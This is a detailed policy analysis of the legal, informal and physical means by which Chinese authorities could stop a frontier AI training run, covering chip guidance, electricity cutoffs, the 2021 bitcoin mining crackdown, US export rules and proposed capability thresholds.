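On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia, the US company whose chips dominate AI training, and asked it to explain possible security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits on China. The CAC published the summons, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained any hidden means of access or control.

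The only accounts of what officials told the Chinese buyers come from anonymous sources in press reports. Bloomberg reported on 12 August that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. On 17 September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others that week to stop testing and ordering a newer chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of these chips and had begun testing, but they told their suppliers to stop after the instruction.

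If the Financial Times is right, the largest buyers in the industry dropped their plans to buy the chip within about three days. The CAC published no rule against the chip, and the article mentions no penalty for buying it. This is one of the better examples of window guidance reaching AI developers, because the companies gave up chips they wanted. However, they gave up only future purchases and could keep training with the chips they already had.

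### A training run that official advice reportedly delayed

Officials may already have slowed the development of DeepSeek's R2 model by informal means, though apparently without intending to. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after it released R2's predecessor, R1, that January. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on the Ascend chips but could not complete a successful training run, even with help from a team of Huawei engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. According to the report, these problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned release in May.

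The officials in this account wanted DeepSeek to succeed with Chinese hardware. Even so, an unpublished request changed how a private developer trained a model that nobody outside the company had used, and probably delayed it by months. When the advice proved impractical, DeepSeek set part of it aside, and there is no sign in the report that officials punished it. Encouragement evidently left room for negotiation that an order to stop might not.

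An order of that kind could stay secret for a long time. The chip instructions reached the press partly because many buyers and suppliers had to change their plans at once. If an official asked one developer to stop one job, perhaps a dozen people would need to know.

### The commerce ministry's talks about unreleased models

Officials have at least begun to discuss such models with their developers. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 8 July, describes meetings over the previous month with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). Three people familiar with the talks said they concerned foreign access to the most advanced models, including some not yet released. MOFCOM led the meetings and NDRC officials attended. MOFCOM, the NDRC and the companies did not comment.

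One source said the officials had also considered making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law, and limiting who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups. Two sources said any restrictions might apply only to future models. The officials had not decided on the scope or whether to go ahead, so there was no instruction to obey.

The meetings matter here mainly because a ministry that asks three developers about their next models can learn roughly what they are training, when they expect to finish and whom to call. The proposals all concern who may receive or pay for a model, or who might steal it. The Straits Times reports that legal experts at a round table in May, summarized in the Supreme People's Court's journal, suggested barring the most sensitive open models from public release or keeping them in China. Either restriction would still allow a developer to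 finish its training run.

### Whether the legal limits matter

On one reading of these cases, even a careful legal argument about Article 2 of the Interim Measures hardly matters, because a founder who knows them will stop when told to without asking which article requires it. Ant lost its listing in a day although it had its regulator's approval. Chip buyers cancelled their plans although they had broken no law. Officials who lack a rule can also write one later, as the CAC did after it opened its review of DiDi.

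Cheng and Lim find that local governments mostly steer AI companies with money, and they object to the view that companies just obey state commands. Shenzhen sets aside up to 500 million yuan a year to support research and the training of AI models. Officials also overlook or postpone rules for companies they want to attract. Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis on public roads in 2022, before China had national legislation on liability for them. More than 400 were operating there by 2024. Shaanxi province authorised JD.com's delivery drones a year before the national aviation regulator gave the company a formal pilot project.

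Cheng and Lim explain this by the career incentives of local officials, whom the party judges partly on growth and technological progress in their area. A mayor who has attracted a promising AI developer therefore has a strong reason to protect it. Companies encourage this protection. A study that Cheng and Lim cite, with 6,541 yearly observations of Chinese companies from 2007 to 2018, found that companies spent more on entertainment and donations when local leaders changed.

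Companies also bargain with Beijing. The Star quotes Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, as saying that influential technology companies have won changes to draft policies. The best-known example is the softening of the CAC's 2023 draft rules on generative AI, whose training data requirements would have set Chinese developers back by months.

Legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang similarly argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the new AI rules offer the public little protection and mainly signal to the industry that the state wants it to grow. Zhang also warns that this lenience could let dangers build up until an accident happens.

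Zhang's earlier book, *High Wire* (2024), helps to explain how the same state can be so permissive and so harsh. Information passes slowly up a steep hierarchy, and agencies hesitate to act against an industry that the leadership favours. Once a problem is serious enough to alarm the leadership, the leadership changes its signals and the agencies compete to show zeal. They often go too far, and the leadership later has to calm the market. Ant fits this pattern well, and driverless cars fit it on a smaller scale. Carmakers expected approval for certain autonomous systems in 2025, and some had begun preparing for mass production. Then three students died in a Xiaomi car using assisted driving, and regulators slowed the approvals, according to The Star.

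The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. Most of the bargaining that Cheng and Lim document took place when the central government wanted the technology or was undecided, so their cases are poor evidence of what a company could win after the top leadership had decided to stop it. The Ant case and the chip instructions, in turn, tell us little about what an ordinary regional regulator could achieve. If a provincial CAC official without Beijing's support asked DeepSeek to abandon its next model, the governor might soon object.

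The law still matters in practice. An informal order depends on people who have something to lose, and the data-centre operator in Inner Mongolia has obligations to other customers. It will probably disconnect one tenant on request if the tenant agrees, but it may want a document before it seals a hall that serves twenty. A foreign investor might accept a published order as a reason for a delay but sue over an unexplained delay. An oral request can also easily lapse if the official who made it moves to another post or a different ministry urges the company to catch up with its American rivals.

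Suppose Zhejiang's CAC office phones the Hangzhou developer on the morning of 5 July 2027 and asks it to pause training, and the founder believes the request comes from Beijing. Even if the founder spent an hour calling acquaintances in the city government to find out how serious the request was, the engineers could save a checkpoint and stop the run before lunch. Among formal powers, only an emergency measure would be likely to work as quickly.

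After a telephone order, officials would have to rely on the company's word that it had stopped the training job, because the call would not give them an inventory of the machines, a copy of the logs or a count of the checkpoints. If the developer restarted the job under another name on a different cluster, officials might not notice for weeks. To rule that out, they would have to send inspectors, who would need a legal power to enter the data centre if the company or the operator stopped cooperating.

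## Stopping a run by cutting off computing power or electricity

Officials who do not trust a developer to stop its own training run can turn to the companies that supply its chips, network and electricity. The state owns many of these companies, and cutting off supply works on any computation in China, whatever the model's legal status.

### Who owns the machines

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated that the computing power available to Chinese companies equaled that of about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and the comparison is based on calculating speed.

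| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
| Chips that Chinese companies use remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |

The first three rows cover about 1.8 million units inside China. The official figure is similar. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), a summary from China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), reports that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, roughly what one H100 can do at the 16-bit precision common in training.

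Private companies own much of the computing equipment. The research group Epoch AI has a category for chips sold to Chinese companies in its database *AI Chip Owners*, but warns that this does not mean the government owns them. Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu have sizeable AI cloud businesses, according to *China's AI Policies* by Jernite, Chen and colleagues. State-owned companies also build computing centres, such as China Mobile's in Chengdu, which offers computing for model training to other state-owned companies.

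Wallstreetcn's *The three major telecom operators have launched a battle for computing power* (2025) put the combined AI computing power of China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom at more than 100,000 petaflops. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025) put the national total at 788,000 petaflops at the end of June, so the three operators had at least an eighth of it. The party appoints their top executives, so the operators would be unlikely to demand a legal argument before disconnecting a customer.

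Any cloud company can cut off one customer within minutes, without affecting others, by suspending the account, blocking the network connection or switching off particular racks. Cloud contracts commonly let the supplier suspend service when the authorities require it. If a developer owns its cluster, officials would have to enter the building or cut its electricity.

### Approvals, inspections and the electricity supply

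State Grid, which the central government owns, delivers electricity to most of China. China Southern Power Grid serves five southern provinces, and western Inner Mongolia has a power company owned by the regional government. The Electricity Law requires suppliers to provide continuous power while the system is working normally. They can interrupt it, with notice, for repairs, lawful rationing or a customer's illegal use of electricity. None of these reasons covers a law-abiding data centre whose tenant has a model that worries officials. To cut it off lawfully, officials would need an order under another law, such as one granting emergency powers.

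Power rationing can stop operations quickly. In August 2022, when drought reduced Sichuan's hydropower, the province told factories in most of its cities to stop production for six days, then extended the closure. The factories, some owned by well-known manufacturers, had broken no rule. But Sichuan had a real shortage, and a city with plenty of power would find it hard to justify rationing one data centre.

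A large data centre also needs an energy review before construction, and a telecoms licence if it rents out capacity. The Energy Conservation Law lets officials stop a site that breaches mandatory efficiency standards until the owner improves it. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织开展 2026 年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) puts computing facilities on the same inspection programme as steelworks and oil refineries. Part of the programme covers facilities with more than 800 standard racks, or about 2 megawatts at the usual Chinese figure of 2.5 kilowatts per rack.

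Suppose the Hangzhou developer rents 3,000 H100-class chips. With servers and cooling, each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so the run draws

3,000 × 1.4 kW = 4,200 kW, or 4.2 megawatts.

A similar rule in Inner Mongolia would therefore bring energy inspectors into the building. But they would check how efficiently it uses electricity, so an operator with good cooling would pass the inspection regardless of what its customers were training.

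### What a power cut does to a run

Cutting the grid supply may not stop the chips immediately. Large data centres have batteries that last for minutes, and many have diesel generators with fuel for hours. While backup power lasts, engineers could save a final checkpoint. Officials would also have to make the operator leave the generators off.

If the power fails without warning, engineers resume from the last checkpoint that the software finished saving. With hourly checkpoints, an outage at a random moment destroys half an hour of work on average. The Hangzhou developer's hypothetical budget of 90 million yuan for three months comes to about a million yuan a day, so half an hour costs about 21,000 yuan.

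Restarting is harder after an abrupt shutdown, because some hardware usually fails and engineers have to test the rest. But the loss depends mostly on how long the power stays off. If chip rent makes up nearly all of the budget and the developer still has to pay it, 30 idle days would cost about 30 million yuan. The unfinished model would still be intact afterward.

### The 2021 shutdown of cryptocurrency mining

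In 2021 the Chinese authorities closed most of the country's large bitcoin mining industry in a few months, partly by cutting off its electricity. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that make enormous numbers of guesses to solve a mathematical puzzle. The first to find a valid answer adds the next batch of transactions to bitcoin's public record and earns new coins. Like an AI training run, a bitcoin mine needs chips and power around the clock.

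Inner Mongolia gave the first regional warning in late February, when it proposed to ban new bitcoin mines and close existing ones by the end of April to help meet emissions targets, according to Caixin's *The Fall of China's Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021). On 21 May a State Council committee promised a national crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading. Unlock Blockchain's *China's crackdown on Bitcoin mining continues* describes the crackdown as one of several measures to control financial risk, at a time when China produced more than half of the world's bitcoin.

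Provincial orders followed within three weeks, some with very short deadlines. Officials at Xinjiang's Zhundong industrial park had to close its bitcoin mines by 2 pm on 9 June, according to The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (2021). The same day, Qinghai's industry regulator ordered every mine in the province to close, according to Caixin's *Qinghai Province Orders Closure of All Cryptocurrency Mines* (2021). Silicon UK's *China Regions Order Bitcoin Mining Shutdown* reports that Qinghai also barred companies from supplying miners with sites or power, and threatened to punish mines that posed as data or supercomputing centres.

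Miners had hoped that Sichuan would be more lenient because they mostly used its plentiful hydropower. On Friday 18 June, the province's planning and energy authorities ordered a crackdown that began with 26 suspected mining companies, according to CoinDesk's *Sichuan Becomes Latest Chinese Province to Order Bitcoin Miner Shutdown*. State Grid had identified these companies. DW reported that power companies had to stop supplying miners by Sunday, while local governments searched for other miners. Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021) cites Chinese media reports that miners' electricity went off across the province at midnight that Sunday. An official document gave local governments until 25 June to complete their inspections, according to Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021).

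The power went off about two days after Sichuan's order, but 30 days after the national statement. One estimate, in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down*, was that over 90% of national capacity had closed, at least temporarily. The NDRC and other agencies did not issue the national notice with detailed rules on mining until September.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimated that China's share of world bitcoin mining fell from about 46% in April 2021 to 34% in June and zero in July and August, then rose to 22% in September. It estimates miners' locations from the internet addresses they use to connect to mining pools, which combine the work of many miners. Some miners who stayed in China probably hid behind foreign addresses that summer, so the true share may never have reached zero. Mining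 continued in secret for years. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China's share had recovered to about 14%, with activity in Xinjiang, where electricity was cheap and some data centres had spare capacity.

### How AI clusters differ from mines

Cryptocurrency mining in China probably drew several gigawatts at its peak, and AI computing is now on a similar scale. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, on top of legal imports and Chinese-made chips. But an order to halt one developer's run might mean cutting off only a few megawatts in a single building, whereas the mining ban had to reach every mine.

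AI data centres are also easier to find than cryptocurrency mines. Miners could put their machines in a shed beside a small dam, and Inner Mongolia encouraged citizens to report them. An AI cluster needs fast links between thousands of chips, heavy cooling and a large grid connection, so it is usually in a purpose-built data centre that local officials helped to plan. Those officials would know where it is, but not necessarily which customers are training models there.

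Local governments have much more to lose from closing an AI data centre than a cryptocurrency mine. Inner Mongolia led the campaign against mining, but its capital, Hohhot, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million for computing vouchers and 20 million for AI model vouchers (Lian, 2026). Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, subsidises both computing and electricity for the industry (Zhang and Xu, 2026).

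Local support did not protect cryptocurrency miners from the shutdown. Caixin interviewed a Sichuan mine owner whom officials had invited to government events as a model user of surplus electricity. That support ended within weeks once Beijing changed its policy. Beijing saw little use and considerable financial risk in mining, whereas it promotes AI as a national priority. The mining case is therefore good evidence that provinces can cut off computers within days of an order, but not that they would receive such an order for AI.

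### Finding one training run

Officials who know which company they want to stop can start with its contracts. Finding a run that nobody has told them about is harder, because each kind of record shows only part of the picture:

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity meters | The size of a site and how steadily it runs | Which customer or job uses the power |
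| Cloud and hosting records | The customer, number of chips and hours | Usually the model and its purpose |
| Chip sales and customs records | Who bought large numbers of chips | Smuggled chips, resale and later use |
| State computing platforms | Capacity and load at connected sites | Other sites and the content of jobs |
| The developer's own logs | Which model is in training and its progress | Jobs that the developer hides |

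Tracking electricity use worked well against cryptocurrency miners because a shed that uses megawatts day and night looks suspicious, but an AI data centre has an obvious reason to use that much power. Its load may still suggest that a model is being trained, since training keeps chips busy for weeks while demand for a chatbot falls at night. However, a weather simulation, or a finished model generating training data for another, can use power just as steadily. If several customers share a data hall, the grid company's meter may show only their combined use.

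The state is collecting more data about computing capacity, mainly so that fewer chips stand idle. In January 2026, MIIT called for automated monitoring in all 31 mainland provinces and at key computing companies by the end of the year, CCTV News reported. Shanghai's data bureau and its telecoms regulator invited suppliers to join a city platform if they reported the type and amount of their computing power. By July 2026, 1.45 million of the country's 2.45 million petaflops had joined a monitoring and scheduling platform, according to *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, Daily News' short summary of an official announcement. About 41% of national capacity was still outside the platform.

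A platform that records capacity and load would not identify the Hangzhou developer's run, even if the site were connected to it. The run's 3,000 chips are about one six-hundredth of ChinaTalk's estimate for computing inside China. A cloud company's invoices would be more useful, because few customers rent that many chips for months. Officials could ask the largest suppliers for a list of such customers, then ask each customer what it was training. To check the answers, they would need the job logs and an engineer who could interpret them.

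### Divided runs and state clusters

A developer can also divide a run between data centres. Fang Lei, an executive at a computing supplier, told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that model developers could buy capacity from different companies in two places and combine it over fast dedicated networks.

Distance makes this difficult because chips normally combine their results after every step, which may take only seconds. A set of updates for a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, comes to a terabyte. Over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, sending it takes

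8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 80 seconds.

Researchers have reduced this problem by letting each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their results. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, the sites communicated 500 times less often than in ordinary training. An 80-second exchange slows training very little if it happens only every few hours.

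The way engineers divide the work between sites affects what officials have to cut off. If each site has a complete copy of the model, closing the Inner Mongolia site slows the run, but the other site can continue. To stop the run, officials would have to close both, probably through two local governments. If each site holds only some of the model's layers, closing either one stops the whole run until engineers rearrange it.

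A ministry can tell a public laboratory to stop a training run, and the laboratory's budget and leadership give it strong reasons to obey. But military clusters are under the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. A provincial CAC office could not order them to stop, and their electricity supply may have military protection. Training on these clusters could therefore continue during a civilian halt, and outsiders would have almost no way of knowing.

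### Training abroad and the chip supply in 2026

Chinese officials cannot cut off electricity to data centres in Malaysia or Singapore. According to the Korean news site iNews24, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use foreign chips for large training runs because of the delay on long connections. A reader objected, and the objection seems right, because only commands and reports cross the border and a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters for those.

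Beijing would have to stop a run in a foreign data centre through the parent company in China. If the founder agreed, engineers could end the job as easily as they could end one in Inner Mongolia. If the founder refused, officials could ask the state telecom operators to block the connection, but staff abroad could keep the run going, and the data centre would have no duty to obey the CAC.

The United States has begun to close this route for its own reasons. American rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China to case-by-case review. In May, the same agency's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that Chinese-owned companies need licences for such chips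 even outside China. Neither document stopped these companies from renting chips owned by others. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August the agency was mapping these rentals, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

Under a rule the agency announced on 16 November, suppliers now need a licence for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies remote access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An H100 counts for roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, a quarter of the Hangzhou developer's cluster. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or end access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis*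 (2026), a summary of the SemiAnalysis article. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to five countries with a high risk of smuggling, but US-headquartered companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. Congress is considering tougher laws, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

The rule's effects appeared within days. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reported Alibaba's warning that the rule could affect its data-centre plans abroad. *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Tencent and Zhipu have delayed their next models, and that Alibaba will train its next one on Chinese-made chips. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and run finished models in foreign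 data centres. If that happens, American policy will put more Chinese training runs within reach of Chinese officials.

It will also make a lost cluster harder to replace. Huawei has become China's leading source of AI computing power, ahead of Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. But Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year, according to a September 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Tencent spent less than planned on equipment in 2025 because it could not buy enough chips, China Securities Journal reported. If officials closed the hall in Inner Mongolia, the Hangzhou developer could keep its checkpoints but still wait months for another 3,000 chips.

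## Whether Beijing has a trigger for a halt and would use it

No Chinese rule in force names a level of ability at which a developer must stop training a model. Several Chinese documents describe such levels, but they are voluntary, and the only numerical limits close to becoming law concern exports. Someone would therefore have to decide that the model in the Inner Mongolia hall had become too dangerous to continue before officials cut the hall off.

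### Dangerous abilities in Chinese guidance

The official text that comes closest to a trigger for a halt is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the national cybersecurity standards committee and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, published in September 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, it lists the spread of nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons and the loss of human control over AI among the technology's risks. They cite the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, which interpreted the framework as official recognition that models inevitably absorb dual-use knowledge (useful for both civilian and military purposes) during training. On that view, a model can be dangerous before it has any users.

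The framework grades risks by a system's application, scale and level of intelligence. But it is guidance for future rules, and a high grade does not oblige anyone to stop.

The test questions for registration do not cover dangerous capabilities. Under a February 2024 text of the content standard, providers were to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The national standard that companies now follow has 31 risk categories, which cover content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A model that can explain in detail how to grow viruses might therefore pass if its answers on politics and the other tested subjects are acceptable.

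The most detailed thresholds come from outside the government's rule-making bodies. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

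Under this framework, developers estimate a model's abilities before training, using the regular relationship between the size of a training run and the model's performance. They then test the model before release and monitor it afterwards. A model crosses one of the framework's red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. The suggested tests include WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. High scores are a warning sign, but they do not prove that a novice could produce a virus in a real laboratory. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who use the model with people who use only other sources.

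If the Hangzhou developer had adopted this framework, it would have a strong reason to stop once its engineers found that the model could guide a novice through making a virus. But adoption is voluntary, and the laboratory has no authority over other developers.

### What the companies have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and test them throughout their life. In July 2025, five more companies signed an updated version, which also calls for better assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues report no promise in either version to stop training.

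Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, have made a stronger promise. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, they joined 17 others in promising to set limits on severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep it below those limits. By the end of 2025, none of the three had published the safety framework that was supposed to contain the limits, so outsiders cannot tell what would make them stop. Eight of the twenty signatories had failed to publish one, so the problem is not specifically Chinese.

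Chinese companies disclose little about their tests. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not released the findings.

The state has some capacity to test models. In November 2025 the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model. Zhang and colleagues mention no order against either model, and no Chinese rule requires a developer to stop after such a rating.

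### A proposal for binding thresholds

In a paper presented at a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators require "frontier safety policies" as part of generative AI registration. In such a policy, a developer commits in advance to test for certain dangerous abilities and to take specific safety measures if a model crosses a threshold. A company would have to submit its policy with its other registration documents, pass tests for catastrophic risks and report the results. In the policy, the company would have to set several thresholds above the current model's abilities and state what it would do at each one.

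This would give the CAC a technical reason to refuse a dangerous model, but it would take effect only after the training run, as registration does today. Zhang and colleagues suggest suspending public and internal access to a critically dangerous model in an emergency. That would prevent people from using the model but would not necessarily end training.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tests can miss unexpected dangers and that companies have reasons to under-report what they find. They also describe how easily companies can drop voluntary promises. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems (the difficulty of stopping while others carry on). Zhang and colleagues think this strengthens the case for a legal duty. A law could solve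 the problem among Chinese developers, but it would not bind their foreign competitors.

### The draft export catalogue

Size-based thresholds have advanced further in export control. On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and MOST proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to the official announcement (商务部, 2026).

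The draft's tests for large models are 10²⁶ training operations (single additions or multiplications), 2 trillion parameters or a place in the global top ten. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) treats the ranking test as the draft's main feature.

The Hangzhou developer's run would fall well below the limit on operations. Each of its 3,000 chips can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training software might achieve 40% of that speed. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total comes to

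3,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is less than a tenth of the threshold. Reaching it in the same time would take about 32,000 chips.

The parameter test can produce a different result because many large models use only some of their parameters for each word. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of active parameters times the number of word fragments in the training data. Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time, and learns from 30 trillion fragments. Its training takes

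6 × 50 × 10⁹ × 30 × 10¹² = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

The example model would pass the 2-trillion-parameter mark while using about as much computation as the Hangzhou run. Its total matches that of a real model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. People's Daily Online reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any other open model in the world.

The draft controls would do little to restrict Kimi K3, because they exclude technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic publication. New open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences.

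Some other entries concern AI capabilities. In a statement published with the draft, MOFCOM's spokesperson said the draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. The stated aims include keeping AI under human control and preventing attacks on infrastructure, defence and government systems. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data. These entries are closer to a capability trigger than anything in the domestic rules, but they would not stop a company from developing an automatic malware generator inside China.

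### Why the catalogue does not stop training

A temporary duty to register exports has applied since the day MOFCOM and MOST published the draft, and it will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies, and the duty includes exports that have begun but are not complete. It applies in four situations:

- A company transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
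- It licenses Chinese technology for use abroad.
- The owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity.
- MOFCOM expressly requires registration of another kind of export.

The company reports who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. A purely domestic training run involves no export to register, and MOFCOM can add other situations only if they involve exports.

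Companies seem to have complied quickly with the duty to register. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that an account affiliated with state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. This was six days after the duty began, but neither company had to give up a model.

The spokesperson said the main question was whether restricted technology moved from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as such a move, but serving foreign customers through an app, website or software interface would not. A company installing a restricted model on its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

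The catalogue could still affect a training run in a foreign data centre. If a developer copied a restricted checkpoint or restricted training software from Hangzhou to a cluster in Malaysia, officials might treat the transfer as an export and delay the start. Automatic licences would cover computing centres abroad that Chinese companies build and operate themselves. It is less certain whether they would cover a developer that rents chips from a foreign company.

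A legal threshold for training compute could also be useful within China. Developers can estimate how many operations a training run will use before it starts, while dangerous abilities may appear only when a partly trained model is tested. Officials could require developers to notify them of any planned run above 10²⁶ operations, or add such runs to the ethics review list. California's Senate Bill 53 already uses 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models, so Chinese officials would not have to invent a measure.

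The computing power used to train a model is still only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Better training methods can produce the same ability with less computation, and a small amount of extra training on specialised data can make a modest model dangerous. A criterion based on how models rank on tests accounts for such progress, but nobody can apply it to a model before testing it.

Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December. The legal status of the various texts is therefore as follows:

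| Text | What it measures | Possible consequence | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Application, scale and level of intelligence | A risk grade | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework | Dangerous abilities | Limits on development or release | No |
| Chinese companies' safety commitments | Risks found in testing | Corrective measures | No |
| Seoul commitments | Limits that each company sets | No development or deployment | No |
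| Mandatory frontier safety policies | Dangerous abilities | Planned safety measures, refusal of registration | Academic proposal |
| Draft export catalogue | Operations, parameters, ranking and some abilities | Export ban or licence | Not yet |
| Export registration | Transfer of a listed technology abroad | Registration before export | Yes |

### The planned AI statute

A statute could connect these thresholds to a power to stop training. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law. Caixin reported that Wang also promised legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, with safety standards and ethical norms covering AI's whole life cycle. That should include training, but Wang did not mention a power to suspend it.

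According to the broadcaster Phoenix, Wang also promised transition periods, guidance to reduce the cost of compliance, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products under relaxed rules. Developers and operators would have to manage risks and disclose dangers, incidents and security flaws. The duty to disclose dangers could help officials learn about an unreleased model, depending on how the law defines dangers.

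Phoenix also cites the current five-year plan, which calls for experiments with "trigger-based regulation" (触发式监管). Chinese officials generally use the term to mean leaving a new business alone until it crosses a set threshold, then intervening, so it is mainly a promise of restraint. The approach would suit a capability threshold well, but the plan does not set one for AI models.

Scholars have proposed stricter rules. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law in 2023 that would make companies assess and manage risks before and during deployment. It would also require a licence to develop or provide AI products and services on a negative list. If the legislature adopted this list and included very capable models, officials could order an unlicensed training run to stop without finding a fault in its data or security. The official bill might be much milder. Scholars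 at Zhejiang University completed another proposal in October 2026.

Regulators could also act through standards, which take less time than statutes. The national standards administration has begun work on 29 mandatory national standards, including one on basic security requirements for AI agent applications (国家标准委, 2026). Mandatory standards are legally binding, unlike the standard used for registration tests. But the agent standard's title refers to applications, so it will probably govern how companies build and use agents more than how they train the underlying models.

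### Beijing's response to calls for a slowdown

In April 2025, Xi Jinping called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which shows that the leadership takes AI risks seriously. But he has not called for slower development, and at the opening of the 2026 World AI Conference he encouraged open-source AI and described it as a new engine of economic growth.

The question became more pressing on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. But Amodei also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China and to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to foreign data centres. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that MOFCOM called the essay proof that the United States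 sought technological hegemony. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against fear-mongering and "vicious competition".

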